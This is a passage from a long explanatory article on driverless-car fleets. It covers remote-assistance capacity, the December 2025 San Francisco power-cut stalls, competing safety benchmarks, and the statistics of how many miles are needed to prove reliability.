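The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car does not send another request. Suppose every car drives for six minutes after an answer and then stops until it gets the next one. The queue levels off once requests slow to the 65 a minute that the assistants can answer. At that point 390 cars are moving (65 × 6). The other 2,610, or 87% of the fleet, are stopped, and each waits about 40 minutes for an answer (2,610 ÷ 65).

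A real fleet should do better than this, because many cars would resolve their own problems while they waited and the company could start taking cars off the road. But the company would have to act quickly, since the hypothetical fleet goes from a comfortable margin to having most of its cars stopped within the first ten minutes.

### Models of one team supervising many cars

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) uses the same kind of arithmetic to estimate how many people a much larger fleet would need. It studies one dangerous maneuver, merging onto a highway. The supervisors in its model take control of the car remotely, which is more demanding than giving advice.

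The model calls in a supervisor only when a collision is physically possible. For each vehicle, it calculates the farthest distance the vehicle could travel in a short time:

d = vt + ½at²

where v is the vehicle's speed, a its maximum acceleration and t the time. A car traveling at 88 feet per second (60 miles an hour) that can accelerate by 5 feet per second every second could cover about 500 feet in five seconds. If both the merging car and a vehicle on the highway could reach the merge point within the chosen time, a supervisor takes over until the merge is complete. The researchers estimate that this occupies the supervisor for 15 to 60 seconds on average.

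A car that is about to merge can't join a queue, so any request that finds every supervisor busy goes unsupervised. If requests arrive at random and independently of one another, the share that goes unsupervised is

P = (r^k ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + r + r²/2! + … + r^k/k!)

where k is the number of supervisors and r is the average number who would be busy if there were always enough of them. For the invented fleet on a normal day, r is 50 and k is 65, and P comes to about 0.6%, or one request in 155. During the power cut r jumps to 500, and P rises to about 87%. An unsupervised merge would not necessarily end in a crash, since the model's test for danger is deliberately cautious.

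The number of supervisors also depends on how well the self-driving cars work together. If they share no information, more of them on the road means more merges to supervise. If the cars on the highway transmit their planned paths, a merging car can plan around those instead of every path they might take. Cooperating cars also slow down to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind them. In one calculation, five cooperating cars reduced the chance that a given human driver would trigger supervision from 10% to 7.8%. When the human drivers tended to bunch up behind the cooperating cars, the reduction was about 44%, and with 15 cooperating cars it was 68%. As cooperating cars became more common, the number of supervisors needed generally fell, even though there were more self-driving cars to supervise.

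In 2024, Hickert and colleagues applied this approach to realistic traffic. They used road-sensor data to reconstruct 24 hours of interstate traffic in three California counties on Wednesday, August 1, 2018, and simulated merges at 1,097 points. They gave supervisors five seconds to take over. The table shows the largest number of supervisors needed at any moment of the day in Los Angeles County.

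| Share of vehicles that drive themselves | One supervisor per car | Cars that share nothing | Cooperating cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,067 | 32 | 25 |
| 50% | 10,181 | 48 | 36 |
| 75% | 15,329 | 67 | 38 |

Across all three counties, supervising cooperating cars remotely took over 99% fewer people than assigning one supervisor to each car. Cooperation itself had a smaller and less consistent effect. In San Bernardino County, with half the vehicles driving themselves, cooperating cars needed 33 supervisors, while cars that only shared their plans needed 27. Average speeds fell by about 3% at most.

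Most of the 99% saving comes from how little the supervisors have to do. Hickert and colleagues counted only merges and assumed that the cars could do all other driving alone. They left breaks and recovery time between tasks for later research. Their five-second allowance rests partly on the takeover studies described earlier, whose participants were already sitting in the car. A remote supervisor who has just switched to an unfamiliar car may need longer. The study is good evidence that one team could watch many cars for one brief, predictable task, but it doesn't show how many people a city taxi service needs.

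Combining the three counties' supervisors into one team further reduced the number needed, and the reduction grew as the required reliability rose. Pooling works because one area can be busy while another is quiet. This depends on requests for help being independent, which is a reasonable assumption on an ordinary day. The assumption fails in a common-cause event, when one incident causes many cars to need help at the same time.

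### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked intersections. The company suspended its service until Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

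The cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation first, and these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had coped early in the blackout and that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

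The 7,000 crossings don't easily explain the backlog. Even if each had required a one-minute check, 70 assistants could have finished them all in 100 minutes. Perhaps the requests came in a short burst, or checks took much longer than usual. Cars that failed to cross may have sent repeated requests, or only some assistants may have been qualified to answer. Outsiders would need the number and timing of the requests to tell which.

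Emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo too. City dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, KQED reported in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo had told the regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The company would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

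Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The management failure seems clear, since Waymo kept cars on the road as the queue built up. But the software contributed by sending so many requests to confirm a rule it already had.

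Some robotaxis also blocked others, which meant staff might have to free them in a particular order, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A remote assistant who answers one car's question and then moves on to a car in another city would have trouble noticing this, so someone has to look at the whole street.

Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo later began updating its software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. If the update works, the cars should need less confirmation at dark signals, which would help far more than hiring a few dozen extra assistants. Zoox said in its reply to Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer taxis available to riders. That keeps new trips from adding to the queue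 for assistance, although cars that already have passengers may still need help.

A mobile-network failure could cut many cars off from their assistants at once. Waymo runs four assistance centers and can move work between them if one goes down, but a car without a signal can't reach any of them. Each car would have to find somewhere to stop without advice, which is manageable for one car on a quiet street but much harder when several hundred need curb space in the same neighborhood.

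### Is a fleet that needs help autonomous?

Waymo says yes, because its software does all the real-time driving. It rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow an entire flight, while its assistants respond only when a car sends a request. The engineering taxonomy described earlier supports Waymo here, because it treats remote advice as separate from driving. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Markey asked Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, whether human workers help the cars through difficult driving scenarios. Peña said they do, but that the car is always in charge of the driving, according to The Blaze.

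Markey's office argues that cars which often need guidance still rely heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely. It also treats the fact that companies design their cars to stop when they lose contact with a remote assistant as a sign of dependence. Here the office confuses safety with service. A car that can pull over safely without help is doing what a Level 4 car should do. But if it needs a connection to continue the trip, the service depends on the remote assistants.

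The power cut supports both sides to some extent. Waymo's cars didn't need anyone to steer them through thousands of dark intersections, but the company couldn't keep its service running when too many cars sent confirmation requests at once. The fleet was still semi-autonomous by the definition at the start, because it needed people's work to keep trips from stopping or going wrong. How close it is to needing minimal help depends largely on how often the cars send requests, which the companies won't disclose.

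That rate may never reach zero. Experts in a WIRED article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator How Often a Human Driver Intervenes* expect driverless cars to keep meeting new situations indefinitely, and see remote help as a backstop. A more useful test is whether the number of assistants grows more slowly than the fleet. If Waymo doubled its fleet and still needed only about 70 people on duty, without slower answers or an increase in stranded cars, that would be strong evidence that its cars need less help. Markey is preparing legislation that would require companies to report on their remote operations, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Regular figures for requests, staffing and response times, including on the worst days, would let outsiders check whether the cars need less help.

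## How dependable must a machine be before people are withdrawn?

Remote staff can help a driverless car out of trouble, but they can't brake for it in an emergency. Someone therefore has to decide how safe the car must be before a company removes the supervisor from the driver's seat. No criterion has universal support, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Some proposals compare the car with a human driver, while others judge each danger separately or limit how often equipment may fail.

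### The average human driver

The most common proposal is that a machine should cause fewer deaths and injuries per mile than human drivers do, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Data on human drivers are already available for this comparison. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), about 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven.

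Aviation measures risk by the hour, so a comparison with aircraft requires a conversion:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

At an assumed 30 miles an hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours. The same rate per mile would give twice as many deaths per hour at 60 miles an hour.

The average rate of traffic deaths changes over time. In 2021 it was 1.38 per 100 million miles, so a machine 10% safer than the average driver that year would have been about 13% more dangerous than the average driver of 2025. The estimate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

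The human average also depends on the place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars drive, but 0.10 in Phoenix. A machine with a rate of 0.2 would be about twice as safe as the average driver in San Francisco and half as safe in Phoenix. For this reason, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends a target based on the car's operating domain and on injuries as well as deaths.

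The main objection to comparing machines with the average human driver is that the average includes people who should not be driving. National Safety Council figures in Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) show that 30% of American road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% involved speeding. A machine could be safer than this average and still drive worse than most sober people.

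### A sober driver who is watching the road

Excluding drunk drivers would lower the permitted death rate by roughly a quarter. If drunk drivers cover 1% to 5% of all miles, everyone else accounts for 70% of deaths and 95% to 99% of miles. The death rate for sober drivers is then 26% to 29% below the average, or about 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. This figure is a little too favorable to sober drivers because it leaves out every crash in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, and driverless cars also have to share the road with drunk drivers.

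Waymo also uses a stricter comparison, based on a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), meaning sober and watching the danger as it develops. Waymo compares how well its cars avoid collisions with how well this driver would. The standard is close to what we already expect of people, since we don't excuse a driver for texting just because many others do it.

However, nobody knows how often such a driver would crash. Waymo explains that real drivers are not always in this state, and that nobody has recorded how many miles they drive in it. The model can be used to test whether a car responds well to a danger, but not whether it gets into danger too often. A car that brakes as well as an attentive person but follows other cars too closely might match the model in every test and still crash more often.

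An even stricter goal is no crashes for which the car is at fault. But fault is a poor guide to harm, because a car that often braked for no reason could cause many rear-end crashes for which the drivers behind might be blamed.

### Fewer harms overall

A low crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer total deaths, because a new service can change how people travel. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that public transit is much safer than driving, so robotaxis could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from transit. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

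Suppose that a mile in a human-driven car carries a risk of 1 and a mile by transit carries a risk of 0.1. A robotaxi that is 10% safer than a human-driven car has a risk of 0.9. Each human-driven mile it replaces reduces risk by 0.1, but each transit mile it replaces adds 0.8, so total harm rises if more than one in nine of its miles replace transit. If the robotaxi is 80% safer, each human-driven mile it replaces reduces risk by 0.8 and each transit mile adds only 0.1, so total harm rises only if more than eight in nine of its miles replace transit.

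The transit objection is therefore serious if the car is only slightly safer, but weak if it is much safer. Waymo similarly argues that its cars crash so rarely that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes.

Some harms never appear in crash statistics. By 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that none of the interference reported in the city was definitively shown to have hurt anyone, but a patient can die because an ambulance was delayed. Counting total harm would mean estimating these delays, and nobody has a comparable figure for human drivers.

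### Unreasonable risk and reasonable cost

Car-industry standards use a different test, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, defines an unreasonable risk as one that would be unacceptable in the circumstances according to society's moral values. Engineers list the ways a fault could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and reduce each risk until it is acceptable. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as a parked truck blocking a sensor's view.

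This test can find a serious defect that a good overall crash rate would hide. For example, NHTSA oversaw a recall of a driving automation system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency has not traditionally asked whether a vehicle with a defect is still safer than human drivers overall.

The test is weak because it sets no numerical limit, and the manufacturer usually makes the first judgment about what is reasonable. Companies can also judge each hazard separately, even though a hundred acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks and also counts property damage. But it leaves the company to define "safe" in its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

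ISO 26262 rates hazards partly by how easily someone could control the vehicle after a fault. Koopman and Widen note that this criterion is hard to apply when there is no driver. A steering fault that an alert person could correct may be far more serious in a car without a driver, so a company that removes the driver must reassess many familiar faults.

A related rule in industrial safety is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. An operator must keep making improvements until the next one would cost far more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a $200,000 software change would prevent one serious injury a year across a fleet. The company should make the change even if its cars already crash much less often than human drivers, but it could refuse a $500 million redesign with the same benefit.

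Unlike a comparison with the average driver, this rule gives companies a reason to keep improving after they pass the benchmark. But it depends on honest estimates of cost. The company is best placed to make these estimates and has an interest in inflating them. The rule also needs a maximum permitted risk, because otherwise a dangerous machine could pass if every remaining improvement was too expensive.

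### What aviation's one in a billion means

Aviation requires no more than one failure per billion flight hours. That is about 330 times lower than the hourly American road death rate, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, though this compares failures with deaths.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, applies the figure separately to each "catastrophic failure condition." Such a condition is a failure, or combination of failures, that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The loss of all flight controls might be one. The limit does not cover every cause of an accident.

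The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number came from. Regulators attributed about four accidents per 10 million flight hours to aircraft systems and wanted to reduce that to less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided the target by 100:

(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

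Together, the 100 limits allow one fatal accident from system failures every 10 million hours. American roads have 3.3 deaths from all causes in the same number of vehicle hours, so aviation's target for system failures is about three times as strict per hour as the current road average. It is about 55 times as strict per mile, because an airliner flying at 500 miles an hour covers much more distance in the same time.

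The table puts the numerical standards on one scale. The aviation rows count failures, while the others count deaths.

| Standard | Per 100 million miles | Per 10 million hours at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driving, 2025 | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| 10% safer than that average | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| Drivers not impaired by alcohol (rough estimate) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Aviation limit, added up over 100 failure conditions | 0.33 | 1.0 |
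| 90% safer than the 2025 average | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 0.0033 | 0.01 |

The attentive driver, unreasonable risk and reasonable cost have no place in the table because none of them comes with a rate.

Copying the aviation limits would not necessarily make cars safe. The FAA classes a failure that kills or seriously injures a small number of people as "hazardous", a lower category with a limit of about one in 10 million hours. A failure that made a car hit one pedestrian would probably belong there. A car with four such failure conditions, each occurring exactly at the limit and killing one person each time, would cause more deaths per hour than human driving does now.

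A fixed failure rate works best for parts that wear out or break at a known rate. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software misjudged where the pedestrian was going, though no part broke. Engineers can't look up the failure rate of such a judgment as they can a valve's, and the rate may change with the next software update.

Aviation doesn't rely on a probability figure alone either. The FAA describes probability calculations as an aid to engineering judgment and says that meeting the figure may not be enough. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. That rule also suits a driverless car, which has no driver to brake if its main computer fails.

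### Harms that a good average can hide

Koopman has argued for years that being safer than the average driver is necessary but not enough. One of his concerns is that driverless cars might shift risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a certain distance, and driverless cars covering the same distance kill 40 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by a quarter, but pedestrians, who never agreed to ride in the cars, are 75% more likely to die.

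Separate figures for each group can show whether a machine that lowers total injuries raises them for some people. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark and 86% fewer with cyclists, which is good evidence that its lower total does not include more injuries to either group. Smaller groups are harder to check. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 robotaxi incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged part of San Francisco. But the district has an unusually large number of emergency calls, so the count alone doesn't show that a robotaxi is more likely to get in the way there.

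A second concern is behavior that would be reckless in a person. In 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too. After it stopped, it lost track of her and pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her underneath. A careful driver who had just hit someone would find out where the person was before moving the car. An otherwise excellent record wouldn't excuse a human driver who failed to do this, and Koopman and Widen think the same should apply to a machine.

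Rare events that affect the whole fleet are the hardest to see in an average. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded after a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile network, and they ask what would happen after an earthquake. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would cover about 2.1 billion miles in ten years. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would cause about 23 deaths over that distance. If the fleet's rate were 80% lower, it would cause about five. But if stranded cars blocked ambulances in one disaster and 20 people died as a result, the fleet's total would be about 25, which would eliminate the benefit.

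In this invented case, the fleet would look excellent for as long as the disaster didn't happen. Even a very long record can't rule out such an event, so a company needs to show separately how its cars would behave in a power cut, an earthquake or a network failure.

### Would waiting for safer cars cost lives?

Supporters of early deployment reply that these extra conditions take time to meet, and that human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. The best-known version of this argument comes from RAND, an American research organization, where Kalra and Groves built a model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). It estimates future road deaths from how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how the cars change the amount of travel, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can be upgraded.

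*The Enemy of Good* uses 500 scenarios to compare releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those scenarios in detail.

In the first scenario, people can buy cars that are 10% safer in 2020. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second scenario, regulators don't allow the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Adoption is faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070.

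According to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the scenarios the researchers tried, and in the long term under all of them.

A simplified calculation helps to show which assumptions matter. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

L = D × s × r

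where D is the number of road deaths without driverless cars, s is their share of all miles, and r is how much safer they are. Suppose D stays at 36,640, and that adoption and safety both rise in straight lines between the dates in RAND's scenarios. The first two rows below follow those scenarios. Their totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel grows in its model, but the ratio between them is almost the same. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

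| Policy and assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 90% safer by 2035 | 770,000 |
| Wait until 2040 | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020, but 90% safer only by 2040 | 750,000 |
| Release in 2020, but the cars never get more than 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Wait until 2040, then reach 80% of miles in only ten years | 660,000 |
| Release in 2020, but a backlash stops the cars from 2025 to 2045 | 280,000 |

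In this calculation, early release saves more lives mainly because adoption starts 20 years sooner. RAND emphasizes that cars learn faster when more of them are on the road, but this makes little difference here because few people have the cars in the early years. The cars still have to improve eventually, because if they stay only 10% safer, waiting for a much better car saves over four times as many lives.

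Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's first scenario. In 2026 Waymo's cars covered about 0.006% of the miles that Americans drive in a year, and the company sells rides rather than cars. Slow adoption weakens the numerical forecast, but it also means companies can learn from driverless operation while exposing relatively few people to the risk. A choice between releasing the cars in 2020 and waiting until 2040 leaves out that option.

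Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this, said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report, and had it peer-reviewed. The simplified calculation gives a similar result from the published assumptions, so the case for early release depends on whether those assumptions are realistic.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

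The assumption about public reaction is the hardest to test. RAND cites studies that found little tolerance for machines' mistakes, but gives no figure for how much safer people want machines to be. Many people pay for Waymo trips every week, which suggests they find the cars safe enough to ride in. Pedestrians and other drivers can't choose whether to share the road with the cars, and may be less tolerant.

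*Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), says that two crashes, the Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise dragging incident, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programs. Neither stopped the whole industry, however, and Waymo grew rapidly after both. A backlash lasting 20 years therefore looks unlikely on the evidence so far, although driverless cars have not yet caused a disaster with many deaths.

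In the simplified calculation, delaying the entire 2020 schedule by a year leads to about 26,000 more deaths by 2070, while the 20-year backlash leads to about 490,000 more. By this rough estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that backlash by more than about five percentage points. If the likely backlash is shorter, the delay has to reduce its chance by more.

Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Many of Koopman's conditions could be met without holding back a whole industry. Programming a car not to move until it has located the person it just hit is a limited software change, and a company can keep its fleet small while making it. Preparing thousands of cars for an earthquake takes longer, but the danger is much smaller while a city has only a few dozen driverless cars. It would make sense to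 require a better-than-average crash rate and the repair of known reckless behavior before the first supervisor leaves, and to require stronger evidence about mass failures as the fleet grows.

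## How much operation is needed to prove a reliability claim?

A company can test its car against a numerical standard by driving it and counting the crashes. But deaths are so rare per mile that even a fleet no safer than human drivers can travel a long distance without one. The distance needed to prove a claim depends on the death rate the company claims, how confident it wants to be, and how many people die during the test.

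### The zero-failure rule

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes rare events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a car's death rate is R per mile, we expect m = R × n deaths in n miles, and the chance of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The chance of no deaths is therefore e^(−Rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below R, a company has to drive so far that a car with a rate of R would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

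e^(−Rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ R ≈ 3 ÷ R

Under the zero-failure rule, it takes about 250 million miles without a death to show that a fleet's death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles, a round figure between the American rates of 2021 and 2025. For the 2025 rate of 1.10, it takes about 272 million.

If one person dies, the company has to drive far enough that a car at the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. At that distance m, the number of deaths expected at the benchmark rate, is 4.74. With a benchmark of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 395 million miles. If two people die, m has to reach 6.30, which takes about 525 million miles.

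The company also has to choose its distance in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 250 million miles if nobody has died, and otherwise to continue to 395 million and pass the car if there has been only one death. A car no better than the benchmark then has two opportunities to pass, and about a 7.6% chance of passing overall.

"95% confidence" here means that a car with a higher failure rate than claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean a 95% probability that the car is safe, because the calculation ignores how likely the car was to be safe before it started driving.

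Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported no injuries over that distance, much of it in San Francisco and Phoenix. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a claim of fewer than three injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's current benchmarks for human drivers are 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a million injury-free miles would have been enough to show a rate below the human benchmark in San Francisco but not in Phoenix.

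### RAND's three questions

The best-known study of this problem is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), another RAND report. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than the human one, how far to estimate their rate to within 20%, and how far to prove that they are 20% better than human drivers. The table gives these distances at 95% confidence, using American rates for 2013.

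| What the company wants to do | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger than the first because a precise estimate of the death rate requires many recorded deaths. The standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence (1.96 standard deviations) requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² deaths, or about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

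Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to complete the easiest test based on deaths and about 500 years to complete the hardest. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them.

Fleets have since grown large enough to make some of these distances practical. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, although 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. But most of those miles come from a service the public already uses, so the conclusion about proof before release still stands.

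The 95% confidence level is a convention, and the mileage required depends heavily on it. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components. At that level, the first test on deaths would need only 64 million miles, but a car no better than human drivers would pass it half the time.

### Why a small improvement is so hard to prove

Over a billion miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 10.9 deaths. A car 20% safer would cause about 8.7. Chance could easily move either number up or down by three, so a billion miles would provide very little evidence about which was safer. The expected gap grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that distance. Detecting an improvement half as large therefore requires roughly four times the driving.

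Kalra and Paddock's formula for the third question is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a car that is no better than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of passing. This second probability is called statistical power. Without the 0.842, the distance for a 20% improvement falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but the power falls to 50%, so a car that was truly 20% safer would fail the test half the time. Such a failure could also cost lives, by keeping a safer car off the road.

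| How much safer the car really is | Miles needed to prove it is safer than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 50% | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 580 million |
| 90% | 435 million |

The first three rows use the formula, which relies on an approximation that works well only when the car causes about 30 deaths or more. The other rows use exact Poisson probabilities. Over 580 million miles, for example, human drivers would cause about six deaths, and the car would pass if it caused two or fewer.

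The table shows why the early-release policy discussed earlier would be hard to apply. The policy would allow cars that are only 10% safer than the average driver, but by RAND's own method, proving that a car met that standard for deaths would take 51 billion miles. A regulator who adopted the policy would have to accept weaker evidence, measure injuries instead of deaths, or wait for cars that are much safer than the policy requires.

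### The human sample, injuries and deaths

Americans drive trillions of miles a year, so it may seem unfair to compare them with a fleet that has driven a few hundred million. In fact the size of the human sample hardly matters once it is large. When we divide one crash rate by another, the relative uncertainty of the result is roughly

√(1 ÷ a + 1 ÷ b)

where a is the number of crashes in the fleet and b is the number in the human sample. The smaller count dominates. Waymo illustrates this with a period in which its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. With a human sample of 100 million miles, which would contain about 165 such crashes, the uncertainty is about 19%. With 17.8 billion miles and 29,000 crashes, it is still about 17%. Only more driving by the fleet would reduce it much further.

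Even a huge sample of human driving can give a wrong benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, and counting more police reports would not reveal the missing ones. The death rate for human driving also changes over the years, so a car that beat the benchmark at the start of a long test might not beat it at the end.

A comparison based on injury crashes requires less driving because they are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so the zero-failure rule requires 14 million miles instead of 250 million. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, argued for counting all crashes. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts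 and airbags, which will keep most crashes from being fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year.

Using crash and injury rates to estimate the risk of death is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's, which may not be true. A car that avoided nearly every parking-lot scrape but occasionally failed to see a truck crossing a fast road could have a low crash rate and a high death rate. A lower injury rate is therefore only indirect evidence of a lower death rate.

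Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. It still doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles where it operates for that result to be statistically significant. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so a car that killed people instead of injuring them would not look safer.

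The total is close to the zero-failure distance for the national death rate, but a result isn't necessarily due. The rule works only if nobody has died in a crash involving the cars, and the comparison should use the local death rate rather than the national one. Waymo says it will publish a comparison once calculations made beforehand show there is enough driving to detect a difference. This policy is sound because a company that kept checking and announced the first favorable result would give itself extra chances to pass.

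### Three ways the count can mislead

The first problem is that the software changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases because dividing them would reduce statistical power. It points out that safety researchers often do the same, for example by combining data on several manufacturers' automatic braking systems to measure the technology's effect. Combining is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether to install next week's release.

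Suppose a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week gets a major update every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the zero-failure rule supports a claim of fewer than 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than ten times the human rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that developers must test the same version of the software that a reliability claim covers.

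Conditions also change when a fleet enters a new city. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 21.1 million miles in Austin or 8.6 million in Atlanta. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 3% chance of having none in Austin, so that record is statistically significant on its own. In Atlanta the chance is about 15%, so the claim that the cars are safer there still depends partly on their record in other cities.

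The third problem is that crashes in a single fleet may share a cause. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but every car in a fleet may have the same software fault. If a fleet averaged 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, all in disasters that killed ten people at once, we would expect one disaster every 833 million miles. The chance of none in 250 million miles would be e^(−0.3), or about 74%, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety. The fleet would have to drive 2.5 billion miles without a death to provide the strength of evidence that the zero-failure rule assumes at 250 million.

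Statisticians can allow for some of this dependence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the chance that one failure will be followed immediately by another. But no statistical correction can measure a fault that no car has yet triggered, because it leaves no trace in the record.

### Why testing cannot prove one failure in a billion hours

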